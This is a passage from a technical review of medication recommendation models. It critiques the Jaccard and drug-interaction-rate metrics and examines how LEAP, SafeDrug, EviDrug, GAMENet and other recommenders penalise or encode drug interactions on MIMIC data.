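Patients with chronic illnesses often take the same drugs for years. *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) found that in most MIMIC-III stays, a large share of the drugs had appeared in the patient's earlier prescriptions. Its model, COGNet, either copies each drug from an earlier stay or predicts a new one.

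This suggests a very simple baseline, which repeats the patient's last prescription. In *HI-DR*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) compared it with nine published recommenders and their own. The table gives the Jaccard similarities for some of these, including DrugRec (2022) and VITA (2024).

| Method | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last prescription | 0.392 | 0.452 |
| LEAP | 0.431 | 0.427 |
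| GAMENet | 0.435 | 0.460 |
| SafeDrug | 0.506 | 0.473 |
| DrugRec | 0.524 | 0.438 |
| COGNet | 0.509 | 0.494 |
| VITA | 0.528 | 0.522 |
| HI-DR | 0.628 | 0.612 |

On MIMIC-IV, copying the patient's previous prescription scores higher than LEAP and DrugRec and within 0.01 of GAMENet. SafeDrug, which uses neural networks to model molecular structure, scores only 0.02 higher than copying. The comparison may not be exact, because a first stay has no earlier prescription to copy and the paper's main text doesn't explain how the baseline handles first stays. Kim and colleagues also followed the usual practice of excluding patients with only one stay, for whom copying is impossible.

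Copying does far worse on PRAUC, scoring 0.446 on MIMIC-IV, while every learned model scores at least 0.595. This is partly because PRAUC depends on how drugs are ranked, and copying only gives each drug a yes or no.

Continuing a patient's drugs is often right, so a high score for copying the previous list isn't a fault in itself. But the score mixes continued drugs with new decisions. If a patient took drugs A and B last time and now needs C as well, copying the old list gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 but misses the only new decision, which was to add C. Reporting accuracy separately for newly started drugs would show much better whether a model had learned anything about treatment.

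The best models do more than copy a patient's past prescriptions. HI-DR looks for the three most similar stays among all patients, and for about 93% of patients, none of the three is their own. When Kim and colleagues limited the search to the patient's own past stays, the Jaccard similarity on MIMIC-III fell from 0.628 to 0.534. HI-DR's lead over earlier models is unusually large for this field, so an independent replication would be useful. In ARMED, adding past prescriptions raised F1 only moderately, from 0.44 to 0.48, among 167 patients with earlier stays.

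Simple methods do well even without the patient's history. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, logistic regression reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.487 using only the codes from the current stay, compared with 0.521 for SafeDrug.

### What a shared test is good for

There are still good reasons to test models against actual prescriptions. The clinicians who wrote them had examined the patient and knew things missing from the coded records. Most of the prescriptions are presumably sensible, so a model whose output hardly ever matches them is almost certainly bad. They also already exist for hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, whereas a panel of experts could review only a few, and the experts would disagree with each other too. Any qualified researcher can get access to MIMIC and repeat the test.

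Papers that use the same data can still report results that aren't comparable. On MIMIC-III, GAMENet has a Jaccard similarity of 0.507 in Yang and colleagues' paper and 0.435 in Kim and colleagues'. That difference is about five times SafeDrug's lead over GAMENet in Yang and colleagues' paper. The statistical tests reported with such leads don't account for this variation. Yang and colleagues trained each model on one fixed set of patients and scored it on ten random samples from the same test set, so their margins of error don't reflect the effect of different preprocessing or a different split of the patients.

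A comparison is more convincing when one team runs both models under the same conditions. Fan, Li and Zhu ran IngMamba and an older model, MambaHealth, with the same patients, drug codes, data split and scoring code. The Jaccard similarity was 0.498 for IngMamba and 0.449 for MambaHealth. Both models were scored against the same flawed answer key and used the same diagnosis codes, written after discharge, so many of the flaws should affect them about equally. This would not hold if one model benefited more from a flaw, for example by inferring the drugs from those late codes.

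## The interaction rate as a measure of safety

Most papers on medication recommenders measure safety with the interaction rate, usually reported alongside the Jaccard similarity. *Combating the Bucket Effect* (2025), a paper on one such recommender, gives the usual interpretation that a lower rate means the recommended combinations are safer and more effective. The claim about effectiveness can't be right, because the rate is calculated without any information about the patient's illnesses. Fan, Li and Zhu make the narrower claim that a low rate for their own model is evidence of avoiding known risks, not of safety in general. But the way the rate is calculated causes problems even for known risks.

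### Linked pairs over all pairs

The interaction rate of a drug list is the share of its drug pairs that are linked in the interaction graph. For n drugs with L linked pairs, it is L ÷ (n(n−1)/2).

In the toy patient's list of A, B and C, two of the three pairs interact, so the interaction rate is 0.67. If the model also recommends D and E, which interact with nothing, the list has ten pairs, two of which interact, and the rate drops to 0.2. The patient still has both interactions and is now taking two extra drugs.

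Removing a drug can raise the rate. Without C, the list is A and B, and that one pair interacts. The patient has one interaction instead of two, but the rate rises from 0.67 to 1.

Adding a drug to a list of n drugs creates n new pairs, and the interaction rate falls if the share of them that interact is below the current rate. So a new drug can lower the rate even if it interacts with one already on the list. For example, 20 drugs with 15 interacting pairs have a rate of 15/190, or 7.9%. If a 21st drug interacts with one of the 20, the rate falls to 16/210, or 7.6%.

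Dividing by the number of drug pairs makes sense because sicker patients take more drugs, which form many more pairs, so a simple count of interactions would mostly reflect how ill the patients were. The rate is a reasonable measure of how well a model chooses compatible drugs for a list of a given length, but it poorly reflects how many interactions the patient is exposed to.

Papers also calculate the "DDI rate" in different ways, and readers can't tell from the name which one was used. Yang and colleagues divide the number of linked pairs across all of a patient's stays by the total number of pairs, while Fan, Li and Zhu calculate a rate for each stay and then average the rates. Suppose a patient has one stay with three drugs and two linked pairs, and another with 20 drugs and ten linked pairs. The first method gives 12/193, or 6%, and the second gives 36%. *DNMDR* (2025) prints a formula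 that divides by the number of drugs instead of the number of pairs, so 20 drugs with ten linked pairs would have a rate of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05. This may be a misprint.

### From rates to numbers of interactions

SafeDrug's main safety result is an interaction rate 19.4% lower than LEAP's. LEAP had the lowest rate of the earlier models in Yang and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III. SafeDrug also recommends slightly more drugs than LEAP. Multiplying each model's rate by the number of drug pairs in a list of average length gives a rough estimate of how many interacting pairs it recommends per stay.

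| Model | Interaction rate | Average number of drug codes | Estimated linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0829 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| SafeDrug | 0.0589 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| LEAP | 0.0731 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| GAMENet | 0.0864 | 27.2 | 30.8 |

By this estimate, SafeDrug recommends about one fewer linked pair than LEAP, a reduction of 8%. Logistic regression, which uses no interaction data, recommends the fewest linked pairs because its lists are the shortest. Its interaction rate is close to GAMENet's, but GAMENet recommends three times as many linked pairs.

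The comparison with logistic regression is a little unfair to SafeDrug, which also matches more of the actual prescription. At logistic regression's interaction rate, SafeDrug's longer lists would contain about 15.6 linked pairs instead of 11.1. SafeDrug therefore recommends drugs that are more compatible with each other, but recommending more of them offsets much of the reduction in linked pairs.

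These counts are probably too low because they are estimated from averages. Two lists of 20 drugs have 190 pairs each, but a list of 10 and a list of 30 have 240 on average, so for the same average length, lists that vary more in length have more pairs. SafeDrug's lists probably vary more than LEAP's, because Yang and colleagues capped only LEAP's, at 20 codes. If the standard deviation of SafeDrug's list lengths were about six codes and LEAP's lists hardly varied, the difference of one pair would disappear. The published averages therefore aren't enough to tell whether SafeDrug exposes patients to fewer interactions than LEAP.

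Fan, Li and Zhu report a bigger improvement. IngMamba's rate on the graph of level 3 codes was 0.095, against 0.188 for MambaHealth. But their draft doesn't give the average number of drugs that either model recommends. If IngMamba's lists were about 40% longer than MambaHealth's, both models would recommend about the same number of linked pairs.

### Comparing the models with doctors

Yang and colleagues argue that a recommender with access to interaction data should have a lower interaction rate than human experts. SafeDrug's rate is 0.0589, compared with 0.0808 for the actual prescriptions. Published figures conflict on how many drugs the doctors prescribed, so it is unclear whether SafeDrug also recommends fewer interacting pairs.

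Yang and colleagues give an average of 11.4 codes per stay. *PREMIER* (Bhoi, Lee and Hsu, 2020), which also used MIMIC-III and had the same number of patients, 6,350, gives 19.9. The doctors would have prescribed about 4.8 linked pairs per stay at the lower average and about 15.1 at the higher one, so SafeDrug's 11.1 would be either more than double the doctors' figure or a clear improvement on it.

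The higher figure is more plausible. The Jaccard similarity of two lists can't exceed the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer one. For lists of 11.4 and 27.2 codes, the limit is 0.42, but Yang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.51 for GAMENet, which recommends 27.2 codes on average. A limit for single lists doesn't apply strictly to averages, but the gap is large. So SafeDrug probably recommends fewer linked pairs than doctors prescribe, although the paper's figures, taken at face value, imply the opposite.

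Bhoi and colleagues' recommender, PREMIER, has the same interaction rate as the doctors in their test set, 0.0750. They treat this as a good result, since the prescriptions used for training contain interactions too. But PREMIER recommends an average of 22.7 codes per stay, while the doctors prescribed 20.6. By the same rough estimate, PREMIER's lists have 18.4 linked pairs per stay and the doctors' have 15.1.

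In their second dataset, from outpatients, logistic regression had the worst interaction rate, 0.346. But it recommended fewer than two drugs per visit, so its patients would probably have had less than one interaction each on average, compared with nearly two under the doctors' prescriptions, which had a rate of only 0.196. Few people would call the logistic regression lists good treatment, since they left out most of what the patients were prescribed, but any danger came from the missing drugs rather than from interactions.

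### Weighting the links

One improvement is to give dangerous interactions more weight. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) uses links from the DrugBank database and counts a minor interaction as 0.1, a moderate one as 0.4 and a severe one as 1. If the toy patient's interaction between A and B were severe and the one between A and C minor, the weighted rate would be 1.1/3, or 0.37. If both were minor, it would be 0.07. The unweighted rate is 0.67 in both cases, so the weighted rate is much closer to how a doctor would see them. The exact weights are a judgement. They imply that ten minor interactions are as bad as one severe one, which a patient might dispute.

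*MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out medical consultations, counts only drug pairs labelled as major or contraindicated. This avoids having to decide how many minor interactions equal a major one.

Both measures still divide by the total number of pairs, so extra harmless drugs improve these scores too. Adding D and E to the toy patient's list would lower the severity-weighted rate from 0.37 to 0.11.

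Another option is to weight each link by a confidence score for the interaction. Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HiRef*, did this with scores from TWOSIDES for their own recommender and ten others. On MIMIC-III, every model's rate fell by slightly more than half, and the only change in the ranking of the 11 models was that GAMENet and an older model, RETAIN, swapped places. Confidence weights would change the ranking more if some models mainly recommended interacting pairs with weak evidence, but none seems to on MIMIC-III.

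### Combining accuracy and safety in one score

Because a model can lower its interaction rate by recommending the wrong drugs, Bhoi and colleagues proposed a score that combines safety with accuracy. Their DScore is the harmonic mean of an accuracy measure and 1 minus the interaction rate:

DScore = 2 × accuracy × (1 − rate) ÷ (accuracy + 1 − rate)

One combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 minus the interaction rate. As with F1, a perfect result on one part can't make up for a terrible result on the other. But the two parts have very different ranges. Among the five models that Bhoi and colleagues tested on MIMIC-III, F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.68, while 1 minus the interaction rate stayed between 0.91 and 0.94. Because the harmonic mean is more sensitive to the smaller part, raising F1 by one percentage point at these values improves the score as much as lowering the interaction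 rate by about 2.3 points. With Jaccard similarity as the accuracy measure, the equivalent reduction is about 4.3 points.

The ranking therefore depends largely on accuracy. Logistic regression had an interaction rate of 0.0792, 19% higher than LEAP's 0.0665, but its F1 was better by 0.008. That was enough to give it a slightly higher DScore, 0.737 against 0.735. Even if LEAP had avoided every interaction with no change in F1, its DScore would have risen only to 0.755, still below GAMENet's 0.766. Ranking a model with no interactions below one with a rate of 7.9% may be defensible, since most flagged interactions do little harm. But a score that does this mostly measures accuracy, and a high value is weak evidence of safety.

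Later versions have the same problem. *RES-MR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy and safety to evaluate a recommender based on a language model. Safety is the average of two parts, one based on the interaction rate and the other on a new "risk intrusion score". Accuracy is much lower in these tests because the models have to choose among 593 single drugs on MIMIC-III, and this makes the score even more sensitive to accuracy. At RES-MR's values, raising accuracy by one point improves the score about as much as lowering the interaction rate by 13 points. FLAME ranks second on MIMIC-III by this score, although its interaction rate is higher than SafeDrug's (0.129 against 0.105).

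The risk intrusion score is meant to account for differences between patients, which the interaction rate ignores. It measures how closely the risks of each recommended drug resemble those of drugs that a medical database lists as unsuitable for the patient's conditions. Each patient has a tolerance limit, and only the excess over it counts. This is sensible, since a frail 85-year-old can tolerate less than a healthy 40-year-old. But Wang, Li and colleagues set the limit from the drugs the patient has taken before. A patient whose earlier doctors prescribed risky drugs gets a looser limit, even if those drugs were a mistake or the patient has since become frailer. RES-MR's training also penalises drugs that exceed this limit, so its lead over the other models on this score is not very surprising.

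### Ignoring interactions that doctors also prescribe

The adjusted interaction rate is also based on trust in past prescriptions, but it uses those of the whole test set rather than one patient's history. *Context-Aware Safe Medication Recommendations with Molecular Graph and DDI Graph Embedding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rate to evaluate Carmen, a recommender with a special way of encoding interactions. Because real prescriptions contain interactions, the paper counted a linked pair against the model only if the pair never appeared in the test prescriptions.

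Chen, Li and colleagues ran several versions of Carmen 20 times each, ten times on MIMIC-III and ten on MIMIC-IV. The full model never recommended such a pair. A version without the interaction encoding recommended one pair in 17 of its 20 runs, and a version with conventional message passing did so in 19. They conclude that their encoding "guarantees safety", which is far too strong a claim for a difference of about one drug pair per run.

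Chok and colleagues turned the count into a rate and calculated it for all 11 models. Five of them are shown here.

| Model | MIMIC-III, ordinary rate | MIMIC-III, adjusted rate | MIMIC-IV, ordinary rate | MIMIC-IV, adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 0.0624 | 0.00012 | 0.0659 | 0.00006 |
| GAMENet | 0.0790 | 0.00034 | 0.0773 | 0.00039 |
| LEAP | 0.0862 | 0.00027 | 0.1261 | 0.00006 |
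| Carmen | 0.0875 | 0.00026 | 0.0937 | 0.00006 |
| HiRef | 0.0782 | 0.00020 | 0.0924 | 0.00009 |

On MIMIC-III, the adjustment reduces SafeDrug's rate from 0.0624 to 0.00012, a factor of about 500. So for nearly every linked pair that SafeDrug recommended, a doctor had prescribed the same pair to someone in the test set. On MIMIC-IV, LEAP's unadjusted rate is almost twice SafeDrug's, but their adjusted rates are equal. Carmen's adjusted rate is above zero on both datasets, and on MIMIC-III it is about twice SafeDrug's.

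Chok and colleagues report the ordinary rate in an appendix instead of their main results. They argue that TWOSIDES records statistical associations, that many of the pairs it flags are common in real prescriptions, and that a model that strictly avoided them would contradict clinical practice and lose accuracy. The decision also suits their model, HiRef, because its ordinary rate is higher than SafeDrug's in both datasets. Their argument can still be right, since doctors often keep prescribing a pair because the benefit outweighs the risk or because they can monitor the patient. The interaction graph doesn't include that information.

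The adjusted rate is a weak replacement, though, because a single prescription of a pair removes it from the count for every patient. Yang and colleagues' test set has about 2,500 stays, and their graph has only 448 links. If each stay had just five linked pairs, the average link would appear about 28 times. Almost any link between commonly used drug groups will therefore appear at least once, so the adjusted rate can count only rare combinations.

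The adjusted rate also depends on the size of the test set, because more pairs are excused when there are more prescriptions. Chok and colleagues' MIMIC-IV data has about eight times as many stays as their MIMIC-III data. For ten of the 11 models, the ordinary rate was higher on MIMIC-IV, but the adjusted rate was lower. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this is the pattern we would expect if more pairs were excused simply because the test set was larger.

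The more basic objection is that the adjustment assumes the doctors were right, while Yang and colleagues suspect that some of the interacting pairs are mistakes. If a doctor in the test set prescribed a dangerous pair by mistake, a model could repeat the mistake for every patient without raising its adjusted rate. A pair can also be right for one patient and wrong for another, for example if only the first has healthy kidneys.

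Evidence on actual harm partly supports both sides. In the Australian study described earlier, clinically relevant interactions were common but rarely caused harm, so Chok and colleagues are probably right that most flagged pairs are acceptable in practice. But doctors had also prescribed the pairs that did cause harm. If those prescriptions were in a test set, the adjusted rate would not count the harmful pairs.

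## Penalising interactions during training

A model trained only to match doctors' prescriptions also reproduces the drug interactions in them. Researchers usually counter this by changing the training objective so that interacting drugs no longer both get high scores.

### LEAP's all-or-nothing reward

*LEAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and gets a numerical reward for each one. LEAP builds its list one drug at a time. At each step, it weights the patient's diagnoses by their relevance to the next choice, uses these and the drugs already on the list to make that choice, and either adds another drug or stops.

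The first stage of training makes the doctors' lists more probable. The resulting model still combined drugs that interact, because its training data contained no examples of bad lists, and its lists were often incomplete. Zhang and colleagues considered deleting conflicting drugs afterwards, but this would often leave some of the patient's illnesses untreated. They instead added a second stage, in which the model samples a list and receives a reward equal to the list's Jaccard similarity to the doctor's list. The reward is zero if any two drugs on the list interact, or if a drug interacts with one of the patient's illnesses. Training then makes the sampled list more probable in proportion to the reward.

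A list that contains interacting drugs gets a reward of zero, which doesn't update the model, so training never directly lowers that list's probability. Its probability falls only when other lists become more probable, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. A list with one interaction also gets the same reward as a list with ten.

Zhang and colleagues measured interactions on outpatient records from Sutter Health, a Californian healthcare provider, using interacting pairs from Drugs.com. The share of lists with at least one interaction fell from 2.41% after the first stage to 0.23% after the second, a reduction of about 90%. They write in the abstract that LEAP removes 99.8% of interactions, but that figure seems to be the share of its lists without any. The second stage also raised the Jaccard similarity, from 0.394 to 0.407 on the Sutter records and from 0.387 to 0.434 on MIMIC-III,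 probably because it made the lists more complete.

One example is a patient with type 2 diabetes, high blood lipids, depression and high blood pressure. After the second stage, LEAP replaced the statin pravastatin with fenofibrate, and the blood pressure drug quinapril with a combination of two diuretics. Both lists cover all four illnesses, but statins are the usual first choice for lowering lipids in people with diabetes, so the new list is not clearly better. A clinician on the team rated 100 cases and scored LEAP more than 50% higher than the first-stage model. Any list with an interaction scored zero, so the rating partly measured the same thing as the training reward.

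The average Sutter record has only 1.75 drugs, which makes it easy to avoid every interaction. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, LEAP's much longer lists each had an estimated 12 pairs linked on their interaction graph. If one such pair were enough to cancel the reward, almost every list would receive none and the model would have very little to learn from. Reinforcement learning returned in 2025 with Fan, Gao and colleagues' FLAME, whose training credits each drug for its contribution to the whole list.

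### SafeDrug's three losses

Yang and colleagues included drug interactions in SafeDrug's loss function, which has three parts. The first is binary cross-entropy, which is 1.63 for the toy patient.

The second is a margin loss, which compares each prescribed drug with each drug that the doctor didn't prescribe. If the prescribed drug doesn't score at least 1 higher, the shortfall counts towards the loss. For the toy patient, A scores 0.90 and D scores 0.40, a difference of 0.50, so the shortfall is also 0.50. The shortfalls from all six comparisons add up to 3.45. Yang and colleagues divide this total by the number of drugs, here five, which gives a loss of 0.69. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is zero only when the prescribed drug scores 1 and the other scores 0.

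The third part is the interaction penalty:

penalty = sum over all drugs i and j of link(i, j) × score(i) × score(j)

The term link(i, j) is 1 if the interaction graph links drugs i and j, and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair twice, as (A, B) and as (B, A), so the toy patient's penalty is 2 × (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 2.70.

The training software can reduce the product of the scores gradually, because the product falls as soon as either score does. The number of interactions in the finished list, however, changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so a small change in a score usually has no effect on it. The penalty can therefore fall without any change to the list. If A dropped from 0.90 to 0.60 and B from 0.80 to 0.55, their share of the penalty would fall from 1.44 to 0.66, and the model would still recommend both.

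Unlike the interaction rate, the penalty isn't divided by the number of pairs, so raising the scores of harmless drugs such as D and E doesn't reduce it.

SafeDrug combines the three parts as follows:

loss = β × (0.95 × cross-entropy + 0.05 × margin loss) + (1 − β) × penalty

The part in brackets is the prediction loss, which is 1.58 for the toy patient, and β sets its weight relative to the penalty. These three losses are now common. *Combating the Bucket Effect* and *DNMDR* both used them in 2025, and *DNMDR* gives each a fixed weight chosen by hand.

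### Which drug the penalty removes

The penalty's slope for a drug is the rate at which the penalty grows as that drug's score rises. It equals twice the sum of the scores of the drugs linked to it. For A, the slope is 2 × (0.80 + 0.70) = 3.0. For B and C, which are linked only to A, it is 2 × 0.90 = 1.8. Training lowers a score when the slope is positive, so the penalty pushes A's score down hardest because A has the most links.

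The prediction loss pushes the other way for prescribed drugs. The table shows both slopes, and their combination when β is 0.6.

| Drug | Prescribed | Slope of prediction loss | Slope of penalty | Combined slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | −1.08 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| B | yes | −1.21 | 1.8 | about 0 |
| C | yes | −1.38 | 1.8 | −0.11 |
| D | no | 1.61 | 0 | 0.97 |
| E | no | 1.49 | 0 | 0.89 |

A is the only prescribed drug whose score falls, although it started highest. If this were the only patient and β stayed at 0.6, A would settle at about 0.36 while B and C approached 1. The model would then recommend B and C, which don't interact. That might be a good list if A were a painkiller, but it would be dangerous if A were the antibiotic for blood poisoning. The slope of the penalty would be 3.0 in both cases, because the formula contains only scores and links.

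High scores get some protection because SafeDrug produces each score by converting an unbounded number to a value between 0 and 1, which makes scores near either end harder to move. After allowing for this, the penalty's push is 0.27 on A, 0.29 on B and 0.38 on C. So the most connected drug gets the strongest push only when the scores are similar. In this example, A is still the only prescribed drug for which the penalty outweighs the prediction loss.

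With real data, the penalty also affects broad level 3 codes more, as they tend to have more links. Because all patients share the same model, lowering a drug's score for one patient tends to lower it for similar patients, including any who can't do without it.

Weighting the links by severity could change which drug the penalty affects most. With a weight of 1 for the A–B link and 0.1 for the A–C link, the slopes would be 1.74 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.18 for C, so the penalty would barely affect C. Saxena and Shibata (2026) acknowledge in *GraphDiffMed* that their penalty ignores severity. They used the same yes-or-no links as earlier work, and say that a fair comparison with severity weights would require rebuilding the competing models.

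### SafeDrug's controller

With a fixed β, it is hard to know in advance what interaction rate the trained model will have. Yang and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from control engineering, where a proportional controller makes a correction in proportion to the distance from a target. SafeDrug adjusts β during training according to the interaction rate of the drugs it recommends for each patient. At or below the target rate, β is 1 and the penalty is off. Above the target,

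β = 1 − (rate − target) ÷ correction factor

with a minimum of 0. Yang and colleagues used a target of 0.06 and a correction factor of 0.05.

| Patient's interaction rate | β, weight of the prediction loss | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.11 or more | 0 | 1 |

The range is narrow. The doctors' average rate is 0.0808, and a patient with that rate would already have a β of about 0.58. At 0.11, the doctor's prescription no longer influences the training step, which only lowers the scores of linked drugs. The toy patient's rate of 0.67 is far above that.

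Because the controller uses a rate, it is also much stricter with short drug lists than with long ones. For a patient with a single stay and four drugs, one interaction gives a rate of 0.17, and the prediction loss gets no weight. For a single-stay patient with twenty drugs, 11 interactions give a rate of only 0.058 and no penalty, though a doctor would probably worry more about this patient.

Yang and colleagues describe the target as an upper bound on the rate of interactions in the output, and as a way for doctors to control the balance between interactions and accuracy. The target doesn't guarantee a limit for any single patient, because the controller works only during training. When SafeDrug recommends drugs for a new patient, it selects every code that scores above 0.5, without checking the interaction graph or the target. Avoiding interactions then depends on what the model learned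 from the training patients, and a new patient may need a combination that few of them had.

The reported results are averages, and they exceeded the target in four of the nine settings that Yang and colleagues tried. Even when the average is below the target, a patient's own interaction rate can be far above it. If nine patients have a rate of 4% and a tenth has 23%, the average is 5.9%, which meets a target of 6%. A doctor also can't adjust the limit for an individual patient, because each new target requires training a separate model.

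Yang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they tested SafeDrug only on hospital stays in which the doctors' prescriptions had high interaction rates. They suggest that the model recommends fewer drugs for these patients to keep the interaction rate down. If so, the penalty reduces interactions for these patients partly by leaving out drugs that their doctors considered necessary.

### Other ways of adjusting the penalty

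*MoleRec* (2023) also adjusts the penalty's weight during training. PyHealth, a software library that includes the model, has settings for the target interaction rate and for a coefficient that makes the penalty stronger. Its documentation gives the default target as 0.06, but the code on the same page sets it to 0.08, so someone who relied on the description would train with a looser target than intended.

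Saxena and Shibata's GraphDiffMed, published in May 2026, uses a smooth curve. The penalty's weight is

base weight × (1 − exp(−2.5 × (rate − 0.06) ÷ 0.06))

At a rate of 0.12, the weight is 92% of the base weight, and it shrinks to zero as the rate approaches 0.06. Below 0.06, the formula as printed makes the weight negative, so training would favour interacting pairs. The software may prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention it.

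GraphDiffMed's interaction rate on the MIMIC-III test patients was 0.0718, well above the target. One likely reason is the small penalty. Saxena and Shibata multiply it by 0.0005 and divide it by the square of the number of recommended drugs. For the toy patient, that gives a penalty of 0.00015, about 1/2,000 of their version of cross-entropy, which averages over the drugs. The paper doesn't report the base weight, which would have to be very large for the penalty to have much effect.

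Saxena and Shibata instead argue that some interacting pairs are necessary in intensive care, where doctors manage them with monitoring, dose changes and scheduling, and that a slightly higher interaction rate can reflect more complete recommendations. The first point is right, but their results give little support to the second. CIDGMed, another model in their comparison, recommended slightly more drugs (22.5 against 22.1) with a lower interaction rate (0.0684), and its Jaccard similarity was only 0.005 lower.

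IngMamba, an August 2026 recommender by Fan, Li and Zhu, had an interaction rate of 0.095, above its target of 0.05. Its loss includes one penalty for linked drug codes and another for codes whose active ingredients interact. A controller adjusts the joint weight of the two penalties according to the interaction rate on a validation set, a group of patients kept out of training.

The controller's settings make β change very slowly. Each update changes β by 0.05 times the gap between the target and the measured rate, or about 0.002 when the gap is 0.045. If the controller updates once per epoch (one pass through the training data), β would move by about 0.11 at that gap over the maximum of 50 epochs, although its permitted range runs from 0.2 to 0.95. Fan, Li and Zhu propose a larger penalty weight or a wider range for the controller. The larger weight might well help, but a wider range would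 make no difference if β never reaches the end of the present one.

IngMamba's loss also includes a reward for pairs of codes that doctors have prescribed together at least once. Most interacting pairs of common drug groups will meet that condition, so the same pair often receives both a penalty and a reward. The draft doesn't give the weights of the two terms, so it isn't clear which has the larger effect.

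Researchers have also adapted the penalty to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their records. *FedMed* (Li, Casiraghi and Rousu, 2026) applies an interaction penalty both in the participants' own training and on the central server.

### Setting the penalty from finished lists

*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, November 2026) describes a more careful version. Its recommender, EviDrug, first learns to predict prescriptions from the patient's history and from similar patients. A small second network then learns to correct the score of each drug. This network's training includes an interaction penalty only in a third stage, when the main model is frozen.

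The third stage uses two versions of the interaction rate. The soft rate replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the drug's score, so training can reduce it step by step. The hard rate is the ordinary interaction rate, calculated from the drug lists that remain after applying the threshold. After each epoch, Li, Pan and Qi measure the hard rate on one stay from each training patient. They increase the soft rate's weight for the next epoch if the hard rate is above the target, and reduce that weight if the hard rate is below it. The weight of the prediction loss never changes, so EviDrug keeps learning from the doctors' prescriptions even at high interaction rates, when SafeDrug stops doing so.

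The target is 90% of the hard rate at the start of the third stage. This makes the method easy to use on different datasets, but the target has no clinical meaning, since doubling a model's starting rate also doubles its target.

Li, Pan and Qi tested EviDrug on MIMIC-IV, on NWICU (intensive-care records from Northwestern in the United States) and on SICdb (intensive-care records from Salzburg, Austria). To isolate the effect of the penalty, they compared the adaptive weight with several fixed ones, including zero, and gave each run the same starting model and the same amount of extra training. From each run, they chose the version with the lowest interaction rate on validation patients, among those where accuracy had barely fallen and the average number of drugs had changed by no more than 10%. The table gives the interaction rates on the test patients, averaged over three runs.

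| Weight of the penalty | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0574 | 0.1127 | 0.1260 |
| 0.05, fixed | 0.0528 | 0.1010 | 0.1202 |
| 0.1, fixed | 0.0491 | 0.1028 | 0.1179 |
| 1, fixed | 0.0595 | 0.1170 | 0.1289 |
| Adaptive, starting at 1 | 0.0522 | 0.1043 | 0.1181 |

Compared with no penalty, the adaptive weight lowered the interaction rate by 9.0% on MIMIC-IV, 7.5% on NWICU and 6.2% on SICdb. Jaccard similarity changed by less than 0.003. The SICdb result is the least certain, because the interaction rate fell by 0.008, only about one and a half times the standard deviation between runs with the adaptive weight.

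A fixed weight of 0.1 did at least as well as the adaptive weight, with a slightly lower interaction rate on all three datasets and almost the same accuracy. The experiment therefore supports using a small penalty, but doesn't show that the penalty needs to adapt. Adapting helped the model recover from a bad starting value. With the weight fixed at 1, the selection rules rejected every penalised version in all nine runs and kept the starting model. The adaptive weight also started at 1, but produced an acceptable new version every time. This would save some trial and error, although users still have to choose the target and the speed of adjustment.

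The reductions are also small compared with those from older penalties in the same tests. SafeDrug's interaction rate was 0.080 on NWICU and 0.058 on SICdb, well below EviDrug's, but its Jaccard similarity was also lower, by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

A more serious problem is that EviDrug's penalty is a rate, so training can reduce it by adding harmless drugs. For the toy patient, with a threshold of 0.5 and the smoothing set so that each drug's soft choice equals its score, the soft rate is 1.35 ÷ 3.85, or 0.35. Its slope is 0.18 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C, but about −0.25 for both D and E. The penalty's strongest effect is therefore to raise the scores of D and E, which the doctor didn't prescribe. SafeDrug's penalty has a slope of zero for these two drugs.

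EviDrug's prediction loss discourages such additions, and the 10% limit on the number of drugs restricts them. But a list with 10% more drugs has about 21% more pairs, so a rate that is 9% lower could still mean about 10% more interacting pairs. Li, Pan and Qi don't report the number of interacting pairs with and without the penalty, but they do report it for the final model in patients whose previous prescription covered at least 11 drug groups. On MIMIC-IV, EviDrug recommended an average of 27.8 drug groups to these patients, with 29.3 interacting pairs, even though the interaction rate was only 5.3%.

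## Graphs of interactions and of past prescribing inside the model

An interaction penalty acts on the scores a model produces. Some researchers also put the interaction graph inside the model, where it shapes the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each drug. Many of them add a co-prescription graph, which links drugs that doctors have prescribed together. They hope the model will learn which drugs not to combine from the interaction graph, and which to combine from the co-prescription graph.

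### How GAMENet works

Shang and colleagues built GAMENet around both graphs. The model first summarises the patient with two recurrent networks, one for the diagnoses from each stay and one for the procedures. Each network reads its sequence in order and keeps a running summary. Another layer combines the two summaries into a vector called the query, which the model uses to search a memory.

The first part of the memory has a vector for each drug code. To build the co-prescription graph, Shang and colleagues list every distinct combination of drugs in the records and count how many contain a given pair. A combination that many patients received counts only once. The interaction graph has the usual 1s and 0s.

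GAMENet then runs message passing on each graph separately. In message passing, each point of a graph updates its vector using those of its neighbours. Here, a drug's new vector is a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors, with smaller weights for drugs that have many links. After two rounds, it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. The two graphs give each drug two vectors, which GAMENet combines:

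memory vector = co-prescription vector − β × interaction vector

where β is the weight of the interaction graph (a different β from SafeDrug's).

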